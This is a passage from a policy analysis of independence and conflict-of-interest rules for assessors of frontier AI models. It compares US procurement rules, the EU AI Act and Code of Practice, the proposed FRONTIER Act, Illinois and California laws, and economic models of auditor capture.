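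For assessors, the most useful part of the proposal is disclosure. If the planned work might create a conflict, the officer could list the types of client or industry relationship that cause concern. Every bidder would then have to disclose any such relationships and explain how it would deal with them. The winner would have to report any new conflict promptly. The government alleged a failure to disclose conflicts when it sued SAIC, a contractor that advised the US nuclear regulator while it had ties to companies with a stake in the advice. If the agency accepted a mitigation plan, the plan would become an enforceable part of the contract.

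In other respects the proposal is more lenient than the current rules. An officer could accept a risk of impaired objectivity if the risk seems manageable and the expected benefit of hiring the firm outweighs it. An agency that knew of only one competent assessor could easily make that case. Several of the new duties would also not extend to subcontractors that provide commercial services. A large defence contractor might have to disclose its own ties to developers while the small specialist it hired to run the tests did not.

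The FAR Council has since started to rewrite the entire regulation under a 2025 executive order, and it has left the conflict proposal aside. It began with interim text that agencies could adopt immediately. The January proposal would have moved the conflict rules to Part 3, but according to the law firm Schwabe, the interim Part 3 did not include them, and the Council said it would address them in a separate process. The interim Part 9, on the *FAR Overhaul* website, keeps subpart 9.5 almost word for word and mostly replaces "shall" with "must".

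Formal proposals followed in June 2026. They covered Part 3, on improper business practices and the personal conflicts of contractors' employees, but not Part 9. The Council published proposals for Part 9 on 18 September. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), found no substantive changes to subpart 9.5 in them, "despite a long pending rulemaking". The public can comment until 19 October 2026, and the Council has not said when it expects to issue final rules.

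As of early October 2026, agencies apply either the codified subpart 9.5 or an interim version so similar that the choice makes almost no difference to a conflict check. The *FAR Overhaul* list of agencies that have adopted the interim Part 9 includes the Department of Defense, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security, but not the Department of Commerce, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models. Nearly four years after Congress passed the Act, neither version contains the definitions or the standard disclosure clause that the Act called for.

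The rules could also become less permanent. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a proposed provision under which any FAR section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the Council renewed it. Subpart 9.5 partly implements a 1988 statute, and the 2022 Act requires the FAR to address conflicts, so the FAR would probably still cover them. The more detailed restrictions, such as those on firms that write specifications, might depend on renewal, whereas Article 31 has no expiry date.

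### Who selects and pays

When a federal agency buys a test, the agency selects and pays the assessor, so the developer cannot reward a lenient assessor with another government contract or replace a strict one. Under the EU model, the provider usually hires the notified body that assesses it. The US arrangement therefore removes a pressure to please the developer that the EU's standing rule leaves in place.

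This advantage comes from the government being the customer, and subpart 9.5 adds little to it. An agency that hired an assessor without checking for conflicts would still choose and pay the assessor. A government could also require every assessor it hires to meet a standing rule like Article 31. The EU already combines the two approaches when the Commission picks the notified body for a developer's biometric system.

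An agency that pays for an assessment may want a particular answer, for instance because it has already spent heavily on the model or because political leaders want the country's developers to move quickly. An assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to give that answer. Subpart 9.5 covers the contractor's conflicts of interest but has no procedure for the agency's. It also gives the contractor no right to see the model, so the assessor still needs the developer's cooperation unless another law or agreement provides access.

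The larger limitation is that subpart 9.5 does not cover an assessor that a developer hires for itself. The developer can choose a firm that it also pays for advice, or one that the developer's investors own. Recent US bills to license assessors would address this gap.

A government contract can affect private work indirectly. The agency may require the assessor to give up certain clients as a condition of the contract, as in the licensing example, but the assessor can refuse the contract and keep the clients. A certifier in the EU has less freedom, because some providers cannot sell their product without a notified body, and a certifier that wants their business has to accept the standing rule. A similar rule for frontier AI assessors would have the same force only if the law required developers to use an assessor that met it.

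### One assessor under both approaches

Suppose an assessor earns $10 million a year from two developers, Lab A and Lab B, and from the US government. Lab A pays $4 million for tests of its models and $2 million for advice on its safety framework, the document that describes which capabilities trigger extra safeguards. A federal agency pays $3 million for tests of both labs' models. Lab B provides computing credits worth $1 million, which the assessor counts as income. Lab A therefore provides 60% of the assessor's income.

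The table compares the current US rules with a hypothetical frontier rule that copies Article 31, because no notified body assesses frontier models under EU law.

| Income | A frontier rule copied from Article 31 | Subpart 9.5, applied to the $3m government contract |
|---|---|---|
| $4m from Lab A for tests | Allowed, if "independent" does not exclude ordinary fees | Officer may treat it as a conflict and set conditions or refuse the award |
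| $2m from Lab A for advice | Barred for as long as the assessor holds its status | Officer would probably bar it during the contract and for a period afterwards |
| $3m from the government for tests | Allowed | The contract under review |
| $1m in credits from Lab B | No specific rule, though general wording might cover it | Officer may require the assessor to give them up, or accept them with safeguards |

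The rule copied from Article 31 would apply to the assessor as a whole. The assessor would have to stop advising Lab A before it could gain its status, and the ban would protect both its private tests for Lab A and its government work. But because the ban covers only current activities, the assessor could finish advising Lab A in March and start testing models against the same safety framework in April.

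Lab B's credits are harder to classify. The assessor must be independent of Lab B, which would always be either the provider under assessment or a competitor, but Article 31 has no specific rule on gifts. The credits resemble access if they cover only enough computing power to test Lab B's own models, but are closer to a gift if the assessor can spend them on other projects.

Under subpart 9.5, the officer would review the assessor only because the assessor is seeking the $3 million contract. The assessor's advisory work is the clearest problem, since the agency might ask whether Lab A's model has crossed a threshold that the assessor helped write. The officer could require the assessor to end that work, and could have the agency pay for computing so that the assessor doesn't need Lab B's credits.

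Unlike the authority that supervises a notified body, the officer could also object to the $4 million in testing fees without having to interpret the word "independent". The possibility that the fees bias the contractor's judgement is enough to justify a closer look. If the agency hired another firm to test Lab A and kept this one for Lab B, a firm that gets more than half its income from Lab A would be judging Lab A's competitor. It might be harsh on Lab B, or lenient in the hope of gaining a second large client. Hiring a different firm to assess both labs would be safer, if the agency can find one.

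The officer has limited bargaining power. If the agency told the assessor to give up all its work for Lab A, the assessor would lose $6 million a year to keep a contract worth $3 million. It would probably refuse the contract, and Lab A's share of its income would rise from 60% to 86%, or $6 million out of $7 million. The assessor's private tests would then continue with no conflict check. An officer who understands this may settle for ending the advice and the credits, which is the same result the copied rule would produce if applied strictly.

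If both of these go, the assessor's income falls to $7 million, including the $4 million Lab A still pays for tests. Lab A's share drops only from 60% to 57%, because removing its advisory fees reduces the assessor's total income as well as Lab A's payments. The benefit is larger than this small change suggests, since the assessor no longer reviews its own advice. But if Lab A hired someone else, the assessor would still lose more than half its income.

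The assessor would need another $5 million a year from other clients to bring Lab A's share down to a third while keeping all the tests. If the government commissioned and paid for the $4 million of tests instead, Lab A's share would fall to zero. Neither Article 31 nor subpart 9.5 requires that change.

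## Rules written for assessors of frontier models

Neither Article 31 nor subpart 9.5 applies when a frontier developer hires its own assessor. Lawmakers in the EU and the US have begun to fill this gap with rules for the people who evaluate frontier models. None of these rules gives notified bodies a role. Many have not taken effect, and one of the most detailed is still a bill, so for now their wording is the main evidence of how well they might protect independence.

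### Commission experts and outside evaluators in the EU

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Any independent experts the Commission appoints to do this must meet the criteria in Article 68, which provides for a scientific panel to support enforcement. The panel can also prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office to a systemic risk.

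Under Article 68, an expert must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be able to work diligently and objectively, and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Because the last condition covers any provider, a professor who co-owns a company that sells AI software to hospitals would probably fail it, even if an unconnected developer had built the model under evaluation. But the article does not define independence, so it is unclear whether a research grant or free computing time from a developer would also disqualify her.

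Panel members must publish a declaration of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. Article 92 refers only to the selection criteria, so these duties do not automatically bind experts the Commission appoints from outside the panel. The Commission could extend the duties to them through the implementing acts that Article 92 requires, which set detailed rules for selecting and involving experts.

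Under Article 92, the developer neither chooses nor pays these experts, and the Commission can fine it for refusing access to the model. The experts therefore depend less on the developer for fees and access. But these evaluations happen only when the AI Office decides to conduct one, so routine outside testing depends on a different document.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, as well as testing the models themselves. An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or the developer's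 subsidiaries and associates, and if the developer does not control the evaluator's conclusions.

The developer selects these evaluators and normally pays them. "Financial dependence" must therefore mean more than accepting a fee, but the Code gives no threshold. The assessor in the earlier example would still get 57% of its income from Lab A after giving up its advisory work, so it looks financially dependent in any ordinary sense. Lab A would be the first to decide whether the assessor is dependent, and it has little reason to rule out a firm it wants to hire.

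The Code lets a developer skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through a full risk assessment. The second is when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and has failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A stricter independence test rules out more evaluators, so developers can use this second exception more often.

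Signatories also commit to give some external evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions. These evaluators do not need a fee from the developer, but they do need the developer to accept their applications. The Code has no specific ban on consultancy and no cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an evaluator.

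### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in September. A discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had already included a part on independent verification.

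Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would face two separate outside checks. An independent verification organization (IVO), which needs a federal licence, would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. An auditor, which needs no licence, would check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. A developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework, but it should not pass the IVO's assessment.

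A developer would need an IVO only if, over the previous three years, it had revenues of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The assessment would cover models that a developer uses internally as well as those it releases, so a company could not avoid assessment by not releasing a dangerous model.

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, not just of the developer it wants to assess. It would also have to submit a plan describing its methods, staff qualifications and any subcontractors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules within 180 days of enactment. The rules would have to cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for independence.

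This is a standing rule, like Article 31, and is similarly ambiguous. The bill does not define independence from the industry, although an IVO's natural customers are the industry's largest companies. The regulations could treat shares, donations and consulting fees as disqualifying but allow assessment fees. The assessor in the earlier example would then have to give up its $2 million in advisory fees and probably Lab B's $1 million in computing credits, but could keep its $4 million in testing fees from Lab A. If testing fees were also disqualifying, an IVO could not support itself through the work it is licensed to do.

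The strictness of the test would also determine when the duty begins. A very large developer would have to retain an IVO within a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to accept work. If no applicant could show enough independence, the one-year period would never start. If only one could, every very large developer would eventually have to hire it, and the government would find it hard to revoke its licence.

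The bill partly addresses this problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out of the market. It would also evaluate how independent IVOs are from the industry in practice and recommend changes. These reports would give Congress evidence it lacks today, but they could not change an IVO's incentives by themselves.

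### What a licensed assessor could see and report

The developer would choose a licensed IVO. The bill does not state who pays the IVO, but presumably the developer would, since it retains the IVO. The bill also does not set a minimum term for the engagement or restrict the developer from replacing an IVO whose findings it dislikes. The regulations could add such protections. Without them, the licence would limit which assessors a developer can hire, but IVOs would still be under pressure to please the developer in order to be rehired.

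The bill does more about access. A very large developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality and security conditions that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report. It could also use specialist subcontractors, who would have to meet the same conflict rules. The bill does not require the developer's consent for subcontracting, whereas the AI Act does for notified bodies.

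An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If an IVO concluded that a model's safeguards against misuse in biology were too weak, for example, the developer could not hold back the report or negotiate softer wording after receiving it, because the government would already have it. The developer might still influence an earlier draft, because the bill does not forbid an IVO from showing one to its client.

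After receiving a report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it plans to respond to any recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send the government a summary that includes this opinion. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the report, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that seem too broad.

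An IVO that recommends a correction will later judge whether it worked, which creates some risk of self-review. The bill requires IVOs to recommend any necessary corrective actions, so it involves them more in repairs than ISO/IEC 17065, which forbids certifiers to design them. The regulations would need to distinguish a general recommendation, such as stronger monitoring of biology questions, from designing the monitoring system.

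If an IVO's earlier findings became invalid, it would have to send a supplementary report to both recipients within seven days. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment to reproduce earlier findings. The wording appears to allow a different IVO to do this work, which would give the original IVO a reason to be careful.

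### Immunity and the threat of losing a licence

A licensed IVO would be immune from suits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, provided it held a licence at the time. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had acted consistently with its legal obligations would not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

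A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack therefore could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the danger, because the exception does not cover damage to property. A developer could still sue its IVO for leaking a trade secret, because the immunity covers only losses connected with a catastrophe. An IVO would have more reason to fear lawsuits from its client than from the public.

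The argument for immunity is that small specialist organisations could not survive a claim for thousands of deaths, so few would enter the market. This is a serious concern because the field already has too few assessors. But immunity removes a financial reason to be careful, and Article 31 does the opposite by requiring notified bodies to carry insurance.

The licence rules partly replace that reason. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make that correction. An IVO would therefore protect itself by reporting problems. It would also lose its licence if a material change undermined its independence from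 the industry.

Whether the threat of losing its licence would deter an IVO from leniency depends on how often failures come to light. A lenient IVO could please its client with every report, while the failures that would lead to it losing its licence might be rare or appear years later. The threat is still stronger than anything in the Code of Practice, which lets a developer keep hiring a lenient evaluator unless the AI Office objects.

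### Compliance audits in the federal bill and Illinois

The FRONTIER Act's separate compliance audit would cover more companies. A developer would need an audit every year if it had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Very large developers would need both the audit and an IVO.

The bill would bar a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount could depend on the result. These two rules appear in the bill itself, whereas the corresponding rules for IVOs would depend on the Under Secretary's regulations.

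Illinois has already enacted almost the same clause. From 1 January 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual independent audit of any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York have similar frontier safety laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit.

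The financial-interest rule clearly prevents a developer and its auditor from owning shares in each other. It does not expressly cover an investment fund that owns part of both, and it does not clearly cover an individual auditor who still has shares from an earlier job at the developer. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but disclosure does not remove them.

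It is unclear whether the Act lets an auditor also work as the developer's consultant. If Lab A pays its auditor $2 million a year for advice on its safety framework, the auditor arguably has a financial interest in keeping Lab A as a client. But the Act allows a developer to pay the auditor "for its services", and a court might read this to include advice. Unlike Article 31, the clause does not mention consultancy or self-review. It also has no cooling-off period, so a developer's former head of safety could lead an audit of rules she wrote.

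An auditor in Illinois must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but does not need a licence or registration. The developer is the first to judge whether a candidate meets the competence requirement, and no state office keeps a list of auditors from which it could remove a bad one.

The developer also controls how the findings reach others. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. Under the Act, state officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions. The federal bill improves on this by requiring the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Under both the Act and the bill, the developer sees the report before the government does, unlike with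 an IVO.

Both laws require developers to give auditors access to the material they reasonably need, but a developer may forbid copying or note-taking and insist that auditors read documents on its premises. These precautions make sense for model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who stole them could run the model. For ordinary safety records, the same restrictions would make it harder for an auditor to support a critical finding that the developer later disputed.

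If the federal bill passed, developers might not need two audits. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law meets conditions on incident reporting and includes independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. The state would have to designate the federal law first.

### California's registry of auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors who check compliance with state law, and SB 813 lets the state recognise expert assessors. Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

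The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered audit after 1 January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A purely scientific test of whether a model can design a virus would therefore not require registration unless it formed part of such an audit.

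A registered auditor may not conduct an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. The rule could still cover other payments, and perhaps unusually high audit fees, but it sets no limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client.

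AB 1405 deals with self-review more directly than the Illinois law. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. A rule copied from Article 31 would let the assessor in the earlier example test against Lab A's safety framework as soon as the assessor stopped advising on the framework. AB 1405 would permanently bar the assessor from auditing that work if it had helped design the framework.

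The self-review ban applies only to the auditor's own work. An auditor could advise a lab on cybersecurity while auditing the lab's controls against biological misuse, unless the state considered the advisory relationship likely to impair the auditor's independence. A ban on all consultancy would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to decide whether an audit covered the auditor's own advice, but it would exclude more of the few firms with the necessary expertise.

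The law mainly restricts movement from clients to auditors. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the client in a position with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. In the other direction, the people conducting an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way, but they may do so as soon as it ends.

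An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months before accepting such a job. Dropping this rule weakened the law's protection against reports that could be influenced by the hope of a future job. An auditor who expects an offer from Lab A doesn't need to discuss it during the audit, because both sides know they can start talking the day after she signs the report. But a year's ban could discourage specialists from becoming auditors when only a few companies need their skills.

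Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. The agency publishes information about each auditor, but the law does not require it to verify an auditor's independence before issuing a registration number. Anyone can report misconduct, and an auditor may not stop its employees from reporting it or punish them for doing so. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

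Outsiders may have little basis for a complaint about an audit because they may never see it. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client, but not to the state or the public. The report must describe the limits of the audit, including gaps in access, and the auditor must keep the supporting evidence for at least 10 years. The report and evidence would help an investigator who already suspected a problem, but that suspicion would most likely have to come from an employee of the auditor.

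Licensed accountants and accountancy firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's own code and standards. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. A developer could therefore hire auditors who follow two different sets of independence rules. Whether this matters will depend on how closely the agency's standards match the accountants' code.

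### California's voluntary designation

SB 813 gives expert assessors a way to gain official recognition. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating IVOs. California's IVOs differ from those in the federal bill. Under SB 813, developers do not have to hire an IVO, and assessors can work without the designation, but from 2029 any assessor that conducts covered audits must register under AB 1405.

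When the agency writes the criteria, it must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the party it assesses. Independence includes having no operational or management dependence on that party or its affiliates, and reaching conclusions free from that party's control. The wording closely resembles the definition in the EU's Code of Practice but leaves out financial dependence. Instead, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

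The omission makes the rule easier to apply, since nobody has to decide when a paying client becomes too important. It also means an IVO with a single client could meet these conditions. The agency must separately consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement, so it could still set a limit on income from one source. IVOs must report changes in their funding every year, which would give the agency some of the information it would need to enforce such a limit.

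The agency must set up working groups to advise on standards and criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are feasible, and a mix of rivals makes it harder for one company to shape the criteria around its own products. But the companies may all prefer criteria that are easy to meet, and including competitors does not address that shared interest.

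The organisations that promote verification may have interests of their own. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill's January 2026 version, names the group Fathom as the bill's source, or sponsor. The enacted law does not bar a sponsor from applying for designation under criteria it helped bring about. US procurement law would treat a similar situation as a question of biased ground rules, but subpart 9.5 does not apply because California is not buying anything.

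An earlier version of SB 813 would have made designation much more valuable. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption that they had exercised reasonable care. Anyone suing them over an injury would have had to prove otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong one to look for the most lenient certifier.

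The enacted law only makes an audit under a standard identified by the agency relevant evidence in such a case, not conclusive evidence. This weakens the incentive to shop around for an IVO, but also the incentive to hire one at all. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Its effect on capture may remain small unless insurers, investors or a later law require assessments by designated IVOs.

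A later law could plausibly require audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two California laws were a first step and that more audit requirements were likely to follow. The independence criteria that the agency writes for volunteers could then become the conditions for compulsory audits.

### State pilots and the White House accord

Virginia enacted its own IVO law in April 2026, five months before California. According to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026), the state's information technology agency would license and audit organisations that assess whether AI systems follow best practices for preventing injury and property damage, with help from an advisory board.

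A provision in Connecticut's HB 5222 lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five entities for a pilot programme (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The provision replaced a similar one in SB 5, which the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described as a test of whether third-party verification can ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Fathom, which supported the measure, calls the framework voluntary.

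The pilot focuses more on AI products and state law than on the dangers of frontier models, but it includes an official evaluation, with a report and recommendations. The evaluation could provide some of the first evidence on how a US verification scheme works in practice. However, participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out. A pilot with few disputes would therefore not show that assessors can resist pressure from an unwilling client.

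The White House has also relied on voluntary commitments. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable. Some developers have separately pledged to accept evaluators who work inside the company.

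The accord could increase demand for auditors sooner than the Illinois law, which does not require audits until 2028. But a company that hired an auditor with a financial conflict would breach the accord without breaking any law, and no official could strike the auditor off a register for accepting the work. Public criticism would be the main penalty, and critics would first need to know who the auditor was and how the company paid it.

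### How the rules compare

The table combines the Illinois audit with the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit because their independence terms are nearly identical. Everything listed for the FRONTIER Act is a proposal. Where an entry is "No specific rule", general wording on independence might still cover the subject.

| | EU experts, Articles 68 and 92 | EU Code of Practice evaluators | FRONTIER Act IVOs | Illinois and FRONTIER Act audits | California AB 1405 auditors | California SB 813 IVOs |
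|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Commission | Developer | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer | Normally the client | Normally the client |
| Who pays | Commission | Normally the developer | Not stated, presumably the developer | Developer, with no fee tied to the result | Client may pay a reasonable fee | Client may pay market rates, not tied to the result |
| Ownership bar | Independence from all AI providers | No financial dependence on the developer | Independence from the AI industry, details left to regulations | No financial interest in either direction | Barred if likely to impair independence | No specific rule; agency considers financial ties |
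| Consultancy bar | No specific rule | No specific rule | Left to regulations | No specific rule | Auditor may not evaluate its own work | No specific rule |
| Cooling-off period | No specific rule | No specific rule | Left to regulations | No specific rule | 12 months for certain staff who come from the client, none for those who leave to join it | No specific rule |
| Who receives the report | Commission | Developer, which passes available reports to the AI Office | Government and developer at the same time, then the public in redacted form | Developer first, then government and the public | Client | No specific rule for individual assessments |
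| Liability | No specific rule | No specific rule | Immune for catastrophic losses, except wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury | No immunity in the audit clause | No immunity; auditor can lose its registration | No immunity; agency can end the designation |

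## Theory of why paid assessors yield to clients

Under most rules for frontier assessors, the developer still chooses the assessor and usually pays it. Economists have studied the same arrangement for decades in company audits and credit ratings. A simple model captures most of their reasoning and shows which part of the problem each independence rule changes.

### A model of the decision

Suppose an assessor finds that a client's model falls short of the required standard. It can report the failure or issue a false pass. Let R be the future profit the assessor loses if the client leaves, and q the chance that reporting the failure makes the client leave. Reporting then costs the assessor qR on average. Let p be the chance that a false pass comes to light, and L the amount the assessor would then lose through damages, lost business or the loss of its licence. A false pass costs pL on average,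 so an assessor that cares only about money will issue one when qR exceeds pL.

Suppose R is $5 million, the client is certain to leave after a bad report (q = 1), and one false pass in ten comes to light (p = 10%). An honest bad report then costs the assessor $5 million, while a false pass costs it a tenth of L on average, so L must exceed $50 million to keep the assessor honest. An assessor worth $20 million cannot lose that much, however severe the official penalty.

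If a public body assigns the assessor and the developer has no say, q falls to zero. An unfavorable report then costs the assessor nothing, and even a small L is enough. The table uses illustrative figures and changes one term at a time.

| Rule | Change in the model | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | R = $5m, q = 1, p = 10% | $50m |
| Ban on consulting for the client | R falls to $3m | $30m |
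| Contract that the developer cannot easily end | q falls to 50% | $25m |
| Second assessor repeats some of the tests | p rises to 25% | $20m |
| Withdrawal of the assessor's licence | L rises | $50m, but L is now more likely to reach it |
| Public body assigns the assessor | q falls to zero | Zero |

A consulting ban leaves the profit from assessment fees in R. Licence withdrawal adds to L only if the assessor believes officials would use the power. The immunity in the FRONTIER Act would reduce L by removing most damages claims. Public selection moves the power to dismiss the assessor from the developer to a public body, which has interests of its own.

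### Why size may protect an auditor

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper of the same year, explained where R comes from and why large auditors might resist pressure better than small ones. Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor learns a client's business in the first year, so later audits cost it less. Competing auditors anticipate this and bid below cost to win the client, expecting to recover the loss from later fees.

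A frontier assessor might spend $1.5 million on its first assessment of a developer, charge $1 million, and plan to earn back the other $500,000 over the next two years. If the developer leaves after one year, the assessor never recovers the money, so a low opening price can be a sign that the assessor will later depend on keeping the client.

The auditor's profits from its other clients give it a reason not to yield, because it could lose them if a cover-up became known. DeAngelo's theory treats these profits as a "collateral bond" against cheating. A firm with hundreds of clients has a large bond and depends little on any one of them, so L is high relative to R.

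Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and that the theory paid little attention to why clients would want an honest auditor. The second objection matters more for frontier AI. A company that sells shares needs investors to believe its accounts, so a discredited auditor is little use to it, but a developer that hires an assessor only because the law requires one may be content with a discredited assessor that still has its licence.

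Size may also protect a firm without protecting the people who make the decision. Reynolds and Francis (2000) studied the local offices of the five largest accounting firms in *Does Size Matter?*. Measured by clients' sales, the largest client made up less than 0.2% of each firm's US audit business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. An Australian auditing standard of the time suggested that an office should get no more than 15% of its fees from one client.

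Reynolds and Francis nevertheless found no sign that offices were lenient with large clients. Among 2,439 US companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive when the company was one of their office's larger clients. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to lawsuits and damage to reputation, which are worse when an auditor makes a mistake about a large company. In the model, L grows with the size of the client and can outweigh the growth in R.

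The result is less reassuring for frontier assessors because it comes from an industry in which injured investors could sue, while the FRONTIER Act would make licensed assessors immune from most such claims. The data are also from 1996 alone, well before the Enron scandal. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the paper to the US securities regulator as evidence that fee dependence did not justify its proposed ban on consulting for audit clients.

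### Why one certifier may be more honest than two

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004; journal version 2005) reaches a conclusion that is awkward for supporters of competition among assessors. In its model, a new producer arrives in each period with one product, whose quality only the producer knows. A certifier can find out the quality and announce it for a fee, or sell a false certificate for a bribe. Buyers learn the quality after using the product and never again trust a certifier that lied.

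For example, suppose each product is worth between nothing and $1 million, with every value equally likely, and the certifier charges $250,000 for a test that costs it nothing. The half of producers whose product is worth at least $500,000 will buy a certificate, so the certifier earns $125,000 per period on average. The other products sell uncertified for $250,000, their average value. A producer with a worthless product would therefore pay up to $750,000 for a certificate that raises its price to $1 million.

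If the certifier values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today, its future profits are worth $1.125 million, which is more than the bribe, so it stays honest. But if two certifiers split the market evenly at the same fee, each one's future profits fall to $562,500 while the bribe stays the same, so each would take it. With these numbers, no other fee would keep both of them honest.

Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly and can require a fee above the level that maximises a monopolist's profit. A higher fee leads more producers to sell without a certificate, which raises the average quality of uncertified goods. A bad producer then gains less from a false certificate and offers a smaller bribe.

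These results depend heavily on the assumption that buyers always learn the truth (p = 100%). If only one lie in ten came to light, the single certifier's expected loss would fall from $1.125 million to $112,500, and it too would take the bribe. The model also has each producer sell only once, so a certifier's only reason to lie is the bribe. Frontier developers come back with new models, so their assessors also face pressure to keep them as clients, which Strausz leaves out.

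Strausz also argues that separating auditing from consulting, as US law did after Enron, may make capture worse, because it reduces the profits that a firm protects by staying honest. In the simple model, a consulting ban can lower both R and L. If an assessor has three clients that each buy the same mix of testing and advice, the ban cuts the value of each client and of the whole business by the same proportion, so the assessor depends on each client as much as before. The better argument for the ban is that it prevents self-review.

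Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier is harder to capture when it reveals less precise information, because this limits the bribes clients can offer. For example, a certifier that only announces "pass" cannot sell a top grade. For frontier models, however, less precise reports would leave out the detail that makes outside tests useful.

### Shopping for a favourable result

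A developer can get a misleading pass even from honest assessors if it can consult several and publish only the best result. Suppose each assessor wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer with an unsafe model then has a 27% chance of at least one pass if it asks three assessors, and 47% if it asks six. These chances do not depend on R or L, because no assessor has yielded to pressure.

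*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models credit-rating agencies, which grade the risk of bonds and are paid by the companies that issue them. In the model, issuers can hide bad ratings, agencies can understate risk to attract business, and some investors take ratings at face value. These investors don't discount good ratings to allow for hidden bad ones, as an informed investor would. The model predicts that agencies are more likely to understate risk in booms than in recessions.

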